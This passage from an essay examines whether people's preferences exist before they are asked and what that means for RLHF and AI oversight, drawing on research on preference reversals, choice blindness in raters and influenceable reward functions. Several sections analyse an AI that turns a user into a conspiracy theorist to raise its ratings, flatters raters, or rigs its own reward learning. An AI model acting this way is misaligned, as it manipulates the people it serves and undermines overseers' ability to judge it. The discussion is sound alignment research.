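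A person can answer "What do you want?" by reporting a want they already have or by making up their mind. In Moran (2007), *Replies to Critics*, someone wonders how to handle a situation with a friend and concludes that, on balance, he does not want to tell the friend what a reader said about his manuscript. He reaches this conclusion by thinking about the situation, not by finding the want in himself, and nothing more is needed for the conclusion to be what he wants. Moran writes, "The conclusion I reach is my desire". By contrast, a chemist's conclusion that a liquid boils at 80 degrees does not make it boil at that temperature.

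Moran allows that some attitudes may not respond to deliberation at all, and that a person trying to give up smoking may need more than a decision. Webber (2016) objects that deliberation can explain how we know our desires only if we already have some other way of knowing them. The objection is strongest for cravings. The cake-eater may conclude that he doesn't want cake and still crave it. Choosing the tone of an essay is closer to Moran's central cases, because it mostly involves weighing reasons. The writer thinks about her story, the friend whose secret she repeated, and the scholarship committee, and then settles on a restrained tone.

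If she decided on restraint while answering, her answer is an excellent guide to what she wants from then on, but not to what she wanted when she typed her first request. An overseer who grades the first draft against her answer is using a preference she formed later. That may be a sensible way to train a helpful system, but it doesn't show that the chatbot misread her.

### "Undecided" as an answer

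Someone who accepts the reduction claim has a good reply to all of this. "She has not decided" is a claim about a person, and it can be true or false. A chemist who reports that a substance has no boiling point, because it breaks down before it boils, has answered the question correctly. In the same way, an AI would be right to say that the woman has no preference between law and music and wrong to say that she prefers law, and the small-improvement test provides evidence. If Broome is right about vagueness, it may be neither true nor false that she prefers law, so the AI would have to word its answer more carefully, but it could still report that the matter is unsettled.

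This reply still gives an overseer a reason to penalise an AI that invents a preference. It also gives the AI useful guidance, since undecided people need options more than open questions. Even someone undecided between two careers has settled preferences in many other comparisons. Under every set of weights in the table, better-paid law ranks above law, and law with the large rise ranks above music. If an AI chose otherwise on her behalf, an overseer could mark the choice as a plain mistake.

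The reply does not cover what the AI should do when it has to act, because knowing that a person is undecided does not settle how to choose for them. Suppose the essay writer needs something by tonight, and two chatbots both know she is undecided between a restrained essay and an emotional one. One writes the restrained essay and the other the emotional one. Neither has any fact about her wrong, so an overseer who must name a winner needs another basis for choosing. Wang lists three things an AI could do with a hard choice: return it to the person, pick at random, or settle it by changing its own priorities. Picking at random seems fine for Lisbon and Barcelona but badly wrong for Sartre's student, and a car in traffic may have no time to ask.

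A series of choices can also go wrong even when each one respects what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who chooses a musical career over a legal one and is then offered a slightly worse legal career. She doesn't rank it against her musical career, so switching seems acceptable, and she switches. She is then offered a musical career slightly worse than her first, which she doesn't rank against her legal career, so she switches again. She now has a career she likes less than the one she started with. An overseer who checked each switch against her preferences would have approved both.

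Broome answers that when she chose law over music, she also chose it over any worse career in music, and that she should keep to this unless she disowns the earlier choice. This is reasonable if she made the choice herself, but if an AI made the first switch by tossing a coin, she has made no decision to keep to.

Checking whether someone is undecided can also lead them to decide. If an overseer shows the essay writer two drafts and asks which tone she prefers, she may think it over and choose the restrained one. Her answer is sincere and, from that moment, true. But the overseer can't tell from it that she had no preference a minute earlier, or that she might have settled on a different tone if she had seen two other drafts.

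## What if the answer depends on how the question is put?

Even people who feel sure of what they want can contradict themselves when asked in two different ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets like the following.

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
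| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had picked the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

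If a student simply wants one bet more than another, she should both choose it and put a higher price on it, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale should both show the same stone to be heavier. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance.

Careless answers can't explain the result. Suppose that a student truly favours the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes slips at random, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. There are four possible combinations of answers:

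| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safe bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

If random slips were the only cause of the contradictions, these shares would satisfy

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half. So no mixture of true favourites and random slips of this kind would produce the students' answers.

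Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran a more careful version with 14 students, who played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. The students made each decision three times. Before the final decision, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed every time they picked the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

An interviewer then tried to talk eleven of the students out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after the interviewer showed them how they could lose money indefinitely. Two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released the transcript of one interview. The student had picked the safe bet three times but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein asked him to imagine buying the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he preferred,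 and selling that for 401. He would lose 149 points, and the same trades could then be repeated. The student saw the problem and thought he might change something. But he felt that a price below 400 for the long shot would not be right, and he said he would still be happier playing the safe bet.

This probably happens because people think differently in the two tasks. When students set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and reduce it too little to allow for the poor odds. When they choose, they can compare the odds directly. One student said he looked at the size of the prize when he set a price and at the chance of winning when he chose.

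### Are preferences found or made?

Economists disliked this result because their theories assume that people have one ranking of their options. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes how David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit it. They considered thirteen possible faults in the original work, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. The reversals had also appeared in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

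The effect also appears outside gambling. In another study, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their numbers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

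Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. He quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view, at least for decisions that are complex, important or unfamiliar.

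The reversals do not prove this on their own. A student could have a definite preference for the safe bet but be bad at turning it into a price. Some evidence supports this explanation. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to confuse with a price. Two teams of economists also eliminated reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may only have learned that contradicting themselves cost them money.

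It is also not obvious that the choice is right and the price wrong. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of the reversals in one study to "overpricing" of the long shot, meaning only that people stated a higher price for the bet than the amount of cash they would have accepted in a direct choice between the two. Slovic points out that the term does not imply that the choice reveals the true preference.

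### Answers with no opinion behind them

The students with the bets held firm views, but other people answer questions on which they have no view. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

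Converse considered a "black and white" model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If 30% of people had fixed opinions, all of them would repeat their earlier answers, and so would half of the remaining 70%, for a total of 65%.

Converse's best evidence for the model was that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third better. The model fitted almost perfectly the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, and he thought that a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

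To check whether the questions were just badly written, Converse picked out people who had raised a subject themselves during the interviews. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were much more stable, which suggests that the wording was good enough for people who had thought about it. Researchers now call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

Repeating a question helps expose non-attitudes, but it can miss preference reversals. The student in the transcript made the same choice three times and priced the long shot higher three times, so each answer would have passed a retest like Park and colleagues'.

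### Raters who do not notice a swap

AI developers collect large numbers of such answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters compare two AI replies to the same message and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns from these choices to score new replies, and the developer trains the AI to produce replies that score well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) argues that developers usually assume the choices don't depend on how they are collected.

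To test how closely people keep track of their own choices, Wu asked 50 people recruited online to each compare 20 pairs of AI replies. After four of those comparisons, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. People pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). Psychologists call this choice blindness. They first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, where people noticed only 13% of swaps at the time.

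One of Wu's comparisons was about why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant picked a reply about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

It is tempting to conclude that such people never had a preference. But they had read two unfamiliar texts among many others, and the page told them which one they had picked. They may have forgotten their choice or trusted the page. Their justifications also suggest that many had a reason for it:

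| What the person wrote | Cases out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Pointed out the swap | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the reply they had really picked | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 |
| Was too vague to tell | 71 |

The 69 justifications in the second row are hard to explain unless people remembered something they had liked about the original reply. Silence is also poor evidence that a participant missed the swap, because nine who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

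The experiment is also limited because the swap came after the choice. An ordinary rating system would already have stored the rater's actual choice by then, and it would not normally ask for a justification. The experiment shows that raters are unlikely to notice a recording error, but it doesn't show that the recorded choices are wrong.

But a swap can influence what people choose later. Wu cites an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people's false beliefs about which face they had picked influenced their later choices. In another, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted how those people intended to vote. These results support Slovic's view better than the failure to notice does. If people infer what they like from what they seem to have chosen, a false record can help produce the preference it describes. An overseer who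 checked the record by asking again might then find it correct.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much wrong answers harm a reward model. Wu trained two small reward models on a public collection of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels marking which reply was better. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores for the better and the worse reply halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

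Developers often check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, or how often it scores the better reply higher, but the damage from wrong labels barely showed up in this measure. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 4.5 points when 30% were.

The result also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the two replies were closest, the gap in scores almost disappeared. Reversing the 30% with the clearest difference left the gap largely intact. Raters' answers are also most likely to depend on how the question is asked when the two replies are close.

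Some of Wu's other results are less surprising than they sound. When half the labels were wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies worked no better than picking at random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which reply is better. Wu also warns that the chosen replies' scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, giving an illusion of improvement. This is expected, since the highest of 64 scores will normally be higher than the highest of 32 even if the scores are meaningless.

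Wu's experiment also treats the original labels as the correct answers. The researchers who created the dataset agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. The results therefore measure how far a reward model drifts from the raters' original labels, which may already differ from what the raters would have said on another form.

Replacing the raters with AI judges does not remove the difficulty. Wu told fifteen AI models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the reply they had in fact rejected. Nine corrected the error almost every time. But when Wu described their choice accurately and then said that the other reply was much better and they should reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

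### Telling one kind of answer from another

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) want developers to find out which of four kinds of answer they have before deciding what to do with it. In each example below, one rater scored the same AI reply more than once, on a scale up to 100.

| Kind of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
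| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | A standard reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater puts a view together from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: something went wrong in the rating | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
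| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

One proposal uses four tests to tell genuine preferences from other kinds of answers. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the replies, or compare the rater's answers to related questions. Answers that change when the same question is repeated suggest a non-attitude. Answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and answers that change with the order suggest that the rater is not taking enough care. A genuine preference should pass all four tests and also predict what the rater does.

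The tests miss consistent differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative", and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would be consistent, but they would be answering different questions. To discover this, a developer would have to interview the raters or compare how different groups use the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried their scheme on two existing datasets. In PRISM, the study whose participants PRISM-X returned to, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same reply two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

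But all 44 cases had failed the same test, so the test could not have sorted them into the four categories. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them mostly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that sort of reply. They could not think of a preference that would explain the scores for a greeting, so they called those scores a non-attitude, which is probably right. They admit, however, that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside. The categories are a sensible way to decide what to do with an answer, but in hard cases choosing a category requires interpretation.

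In the second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of raters' scores differed by no more than 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30.

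People can disagree about whether two requests are equivalent. In one of the three pairs, one user asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" and says nothing about exploitation. A careful rater could have good reason to score these differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues divided raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five raters, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

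"Inconsistency" here measures how much a rater's scores vary across different requests on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. Nobody scored the same request twice for this measure. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a question about where a chief executive went to college and 90 to a request for a child's private records. She would look inconsistent even if she could repeat both scores exactly a year later. Removing raters like her might make a panel less discerning.

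In the simulations, 17 verdicts were also reversed when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, compared with panels drawn from everyone. These numbers would be easier to interpret if we knew how many verdicts change when the raters are divided at random. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but not that the excluded raters had no real preferences.

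### Could a varying answer be a weak preference?

A developer may argue that people do not need to be perfectly consistent. If a rater picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn its strength. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this approach is often right for constructed preferences, because the variation reflects how she weighs considerations that favour different replies. But they object that the same percentage can arise in other ways.

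Suppose a rater compares replies A and B and always picks the one listed first. She will pick A 75% of the time if three-quarters of the forms list A first, but only 25% of the time if the developer changes the forms so that three-quarters list B first. The percentage depends only on the order of the replies, so it can't be used to tell what she thinks of them.

The developer can fix this by showing each reply first equally often, since nobody thinks the order makes a reply better. The bets have no equally obvious fix, because someone has to decide how much choosing and pricing should each count. If a student always chooses the safe bet but always prices the long shot higher, asking for three choices and one pair of prices will give the safe bet a score of 75%, while asking for one choice and three pairs of prices will give it 25%.

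### Choices that hold however the question is put

The other reply is to rely only on the part of a person's answers that does not vary. Bernheim and Rangel developed this idea in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009) for economists who want to judge what makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent. Under their "unambiguous choice relation", roughly, x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

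The essay writer shows how this works. Suppose she would make these choices among a restrained, an emotional and a formal draft:

| Drafts on offer | Draft she reads first | Draft she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Emotional | Restrained |
| All three | Formal | Emotional |
| Restrained and formal | Either | Restrained |
| Emotional and formal | Either | Emotional |

She never chooses the formal draft when either of the others is available, so both rank above it. But she sometimes chooses the restrained draft over the emotional one and sometimes the reverse, so neither ranks above the other. An overseer could mark a formal draft as a mistake but would have no basis for choosing between the other two. The result resembles an incomplete preference, though the gap comes from conflicting choices rather than a refusal to rank.

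One attraction of this approach is that, under weak assumptions, its rankings never form a circle, even when the person's answers do. The student in the transcript chose the safe bet over the long shot. His prices implied that he would keep the long shot if offered 500 points for it but sell the safe bet for 500 points, so his answers form a circle. To apply the criterion, we would also have to know what he would choose if all three were available. If he took the safe bet, he would have chosen it when he could have had the points, so the criterion would no longer rank the points above it. Whichever he took, one of the three rankings would disappear.

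But the criterion may leave many questions unanswered. Bernheim and Rangel themselves call it "not universally discerning". A single odd choice can undo a ranking. If the essay writer were tired one night and clicked on the formal draft when all three were available, neither of the other drafts would rank above it any more, and she would have no unambiguous ranking at all.

Their criterion, as Bernheim explains in later work, defines welfare directly by a person's choices, without appealing to wellbeing or hidden objectives. This makes it easier to apply, because the economist needs no theory of the person's mind. It also means that an overseer can't use the criterion to tell whether the essay writer had no preference between the two tones or had one that some of her choices failed to express.

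### Which framings count?

An overseer has to leave some choices out to stop one careless click from erasing a ranking. She can often justify this with a fact. If the essay writer clicked on the wrong draft, or a website showed her the wrong text, she did not choose what she thought she was choosing. The overseer can check this by looking at the page or asking the writer what she believed she had picked.

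No such fact settles the matter for the bets. The students knew the same odds and prizes when they chose between the bets as when they priced them. The people who considered the road safety programmes were not obviously confused either. An overseer needs a reason to think the other way of asking is better before discarding one set of answers.

Sometimes the AI's task gives a reason to rely on one answer over the other. If the AI has to pick one bet for the student to play, his choice between the bets seems more relevant than his prices. If it has to sell his tickets, the prices seem more relevant. This is sensible, but it is an argument about relevance that more data about the student would not establish. The argument also gives less guidance when a developer collects ratings once and uses them to train an AI for thousands of different tasks.

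Perhaps the student should decide which of his answers counts, though his decision may also depend on how that question is worded. Most of those interviewed changed an answer when they saw the contradiction, and that deserves some weight. But the interviewer pressed harder each time they refused, so some may have given way without being convinced.

A defender of the reduction claim can still say that it accounts for every fact. The student picks the safe bet when he chooses and values the long shot more when he sets a price, and anyone can check that both statements are true. I think this reply describes the student correctly. But the defender has to give up the idea that "which bet does he want?" has one answer however someone asks, and the overseer still has to decide which question to ask.

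Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic faced the same decision in surveys that ask people to put a money value on the environment. In one study, people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. The three researchers recommended that survey designers act like architects building a defensible statement of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. They proposed breaking the decision into considerations and combining them systematically. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, though people can still disagree about which considerations to include.

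An AI developer makes a similar decision when designing a rating form. Raters can pick the better of two replies or give each reply a score. Slovic reports that people give more weight to the most important feature of an option when they choose than when they assign values. If this holds for AI replies, and raters care most about accuracy, picking will favour accurate replies more strongly than scoring will. The developer could then train noticeably different chatbots from the same raters, depending on the form, even if every rater answered carefully and the developer recorded every answer correctly.

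## What if the AI can change the answer?

An AI system that asks people what they want can change the answer, much as a cold thermometer slightly cools the tea it measures. A chemist can work out how much the tea cooled and correct the reading. Correcting for an AI system's influence is harder because developers often train AI systems to earn people's approval, and such a system does better if people come to want things that it can easily provide.

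Suppose the chatbot estimates that the essay writer wants an emotional essay, and she chooses the emotional draft when she has read the formal one first. If the chatbot shows her the drafts in that order, it makes its own estimate true, and an overseer who then asks her what she wants will find the estimate correct. With an ordinary measurement error, she would want something else, and asking her again would help to expose the mistake.

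A closer comparison is a thermometer wired to a heater that brings the room to whatever temperature the display shows. The room's temperature at any moment is still a fact that anyone can check, but checking it doesn't show how good the thermometer is.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Standard training methods assume that wants hold still. The AI acts, the world changes, and one fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person is always in some cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how she would rate the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. When the AI takes an action a, it can alter both the state of the world, s, and the person's cognitive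 state:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This expression is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′. The AI's actions can now change her wants as well as the world.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal when the AI stops. He would rate the two actions like this:

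| Who is rating | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

These ratings also cover hypothetical cases. Ordinary Bob does not want the content even in the case where he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and Bob the conspiracy theorist wants it even in the case where he recovers.

Now suppose a developer trains the AI to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it, measured by the sum of his ratings at each step. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks do roughly this. Over n steps, doing nothing scores 10n. Showing the content every time scores −100 at the first step, because ordinary Bob rates it, and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100(n − 1) − 100.

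| Number of steps | Never show the content | Always show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the AI plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Each rating accurately records what Bob thought at the time, so measuring his satisfaction more carefully would not help. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for permanent changes. If a person's average reward per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because the gain eventually exceeds any one-time loss of reward.

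The sum assumes that a point from ordinary Bob is worth the same as a point from the conspiracy theorist, and it is hard to say what would make that true. This is a problem for someone who thinks satisfaction is what matters and might accept the result because Bob is happier as a conspiracy theorist. If ordinary Bob knew how the AI used his ratings, he could protect himself by rating the content at −10,000. The conspiracy theorist could raise his own rating in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

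A more plausible objection is that Bob's wants never changed. He still wants to believe true things, as he did at the start, but he now has false beliefs. An overseer could then correct for those beliefs by asking what he would want if he knew the facts. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to count a change of belief as a change in someone's reward function, but they do so because existing methods for learning reward functions do not separate beliefs from wants. The objection seems right about Bob, but it helps only an overseer who already knows that the theories are false.

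An overseer cannot tell from people's ratings whether an AI has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise or lower their belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and they trusted AI more afterwards. A developer who chose between the two versions by their ratings would have kept the one that misled people. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the AI much worse at promoting conspiracies.

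### Holding on to the original wants

One remedy is to judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start. If he starts out ordinary, three steps of conspiracy content score −300 and three steps of doing nothing score 30, so the AI does nothing.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his wants. Under the same rule, the AI should then keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovers, the AI should make him a conspiracy theorist again, even though he now hates the idea. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his wants again every month may not help, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories as long as the AI keeps supplying them. Carroll and colleagues expect a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a user's wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought.

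Judging an AI by someone's original wants can even lead it to change those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, and wants this even if it would not make him happy. He will never pursue it on his own, but an AI could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he will dislike the life. Judged by his original ambition, the AI should make him a poet and keep him one, even though Derek would by then rate every further day at −10. Some readers may think a great ambition is worth some misery. But a developer who adopted this rule to stop the AI from interfering with Derek's wants would get an AI that interfered with them.

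### Whose ratings should count?

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because ordinary Bob thinks it is best never to show the content, while Bob the conspiracy theorist thinks it is best always to show it. If both versions of Bob agreed on the best policy, the AI could follow it without deciding which of them to serve.

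The AI in this example knows both reward functions and exactly how its actions change Bob. More evidence about him would therefore not settle what it should do over the next month. Someone has to choose whose ratings count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | It pays to make her easier to please, as with Bob |
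| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays off even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It locks in early wants and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help her to want better things than she would have anyway, and it still makes Derek a poet |
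| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave the development of her wants as it would have been | It rules out welcome changes and may leave the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the current step only | It favours clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still move her away from that version |
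| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI had done nothing | Any version can block an action, so the AI may never act |

Final reward matters most for chatbots. In RLHF, a rater judges a reply only after reading it, when it may already have affected her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this gives an AI a reason to flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information. RLHF matches final reward only loosely, since a rater also compares two replies and may have a firm view before she reads either.

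Limiting how far ahead the AI plans does not reliably help. An AI that plans only one step ahead will leave ordinary Bob alone because the benefits of influencing him come later. But it will also offer clickbait, which gets clicks immediately even though it later makes people trust the system less. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. Planning further ahead can let the AI account for the lost trust, but it can also make influencing Bob worthwhile.

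ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") and constrained real-time reward behave well in the Bob, Derek and clickbait cases, but they do so by sticking to the default. If ordinary Bob thinks doing nothing is best, no other policy can satisfy him, so the AI does nothing. This is reasonable for conspiracy theories, but a tutor that followed the same rule could not teach a child to enjoy reading if the child currently preferred to be left alone.

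Carroll and colleagues found a case against each of eight objectives, but they did not prove that every possible objective fails. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a general theory of whose wants to serve.

### The same numbers with a different story

The paper's strongest argument against a purely mathematical solution is a version of Bob's story with different characters. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she rates doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges at 100 and doing nothing at −100. In that state, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

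The numbers in Diana's case match those in Bob's, and so do the effects of the AI's actions. Yet many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone will want it to nudge Diana. If those intuitions are correct, a rule based only on the numbers will get at least one case wrong, because it has to treat the two alike. For example, an AI that optimizes for final reward gets Diana off the sofa but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

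One reply is that the numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different. Conspiracy theories are false, whereas exercise is usually good for people, and Diana may have chosen to have a trainer. Carroll and colleagues admit that their argument depends partly on such omissions, though they doubt that anyone could record everything relevant. The reply is still a good one, because an overseer can discover many of these facts, such as whether a theory is true or whether Diana signed up for reminders. But the overseer still has to decide how much each fact matters. If Diana is exhausted after a week of night shifts, for example, the trainer may just be pestering her, even though she would thank it later.

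The model also cannot directly express what a person wants to want. Tired Diana may hate the nudge and still wish she were someone who got up. The next section discusses what people would endorse on reflection.

### Can a developer stop the AI from steering?

Another approach is to design the learning process so that the AI cannot steer it toward a convenient answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain when this is possible, using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points, compared with 1 for medicine.

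| What the child knows about the parents | What asking does | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | It reveals an answer that already exists | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Neither parent is a better bet, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the goal | Unriggable, but influenceable |
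| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child chooses a goal by choosing a parent | Riggable |

To state these conditions generally, let h be everything that happens while the AI learns, π the AI's policy and R the reward function it ends up with. Learning is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π) E[R | h],

is the same for every policy π. The same must also hold from any later point in the learning. The AI then cannot shift the result on average, whatever it does. Learning is uninfluenceable if

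P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where each μ is one way the world might be. Under this condition, events affect the AI's goal only by providing evidence about what the world is like.

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. It is close to a mathematical version of the reduction claim, since it treats the right reward function as a fact about the world and asking as just a way to find it. Learning from the essay writer's answers does not meet even the weaker condition of being unriggable, because a chatbot that knows how the order of the drafts affects her can choose which answer she gives.

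Riggable learning can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother costs a point, whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 point available for medicine. Asking the father would have been better by either goal alone. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the learner already knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided asking, because not asking left its goal half banking and half medicine, and it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 points by this mixed goal. By the doctor's reward function it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

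Making the learning unriggable does not remove every problem. Imagine an AI that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its own side to lose. There is still an even chance that it will want White to win, so the learning is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap.

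Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the AI's goal to something the AI cannot affect. An instruction to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago is safe in this sense. If the person will write it an hour from now, the AI can interfere with what they write. The instruction becomes safe again if it refers to what the person would have written had nobody turned the AI on.

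This works well when the person has already settled on what they want. But the essay writer's envelope might have been empty if nobody had turned on her chatbot. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who wants to protect the process from the AI therefore has to work out most of it in advance and give up some of her ability to correct it.

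### Training people to give the expected answers

People can also deliberately make answers match a prediction. To learn a reward function from someone's choices, a developer needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how that person's wants lead to their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a given preference model.

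Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had participants compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. One common model predicts people will prefer the clip with the higher total score. Another predicts they will prefer the clip with the better driving decisions, even if the rewards for those decisions come after the clip ends. The researchers tried showing people the figures a model uses, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question.

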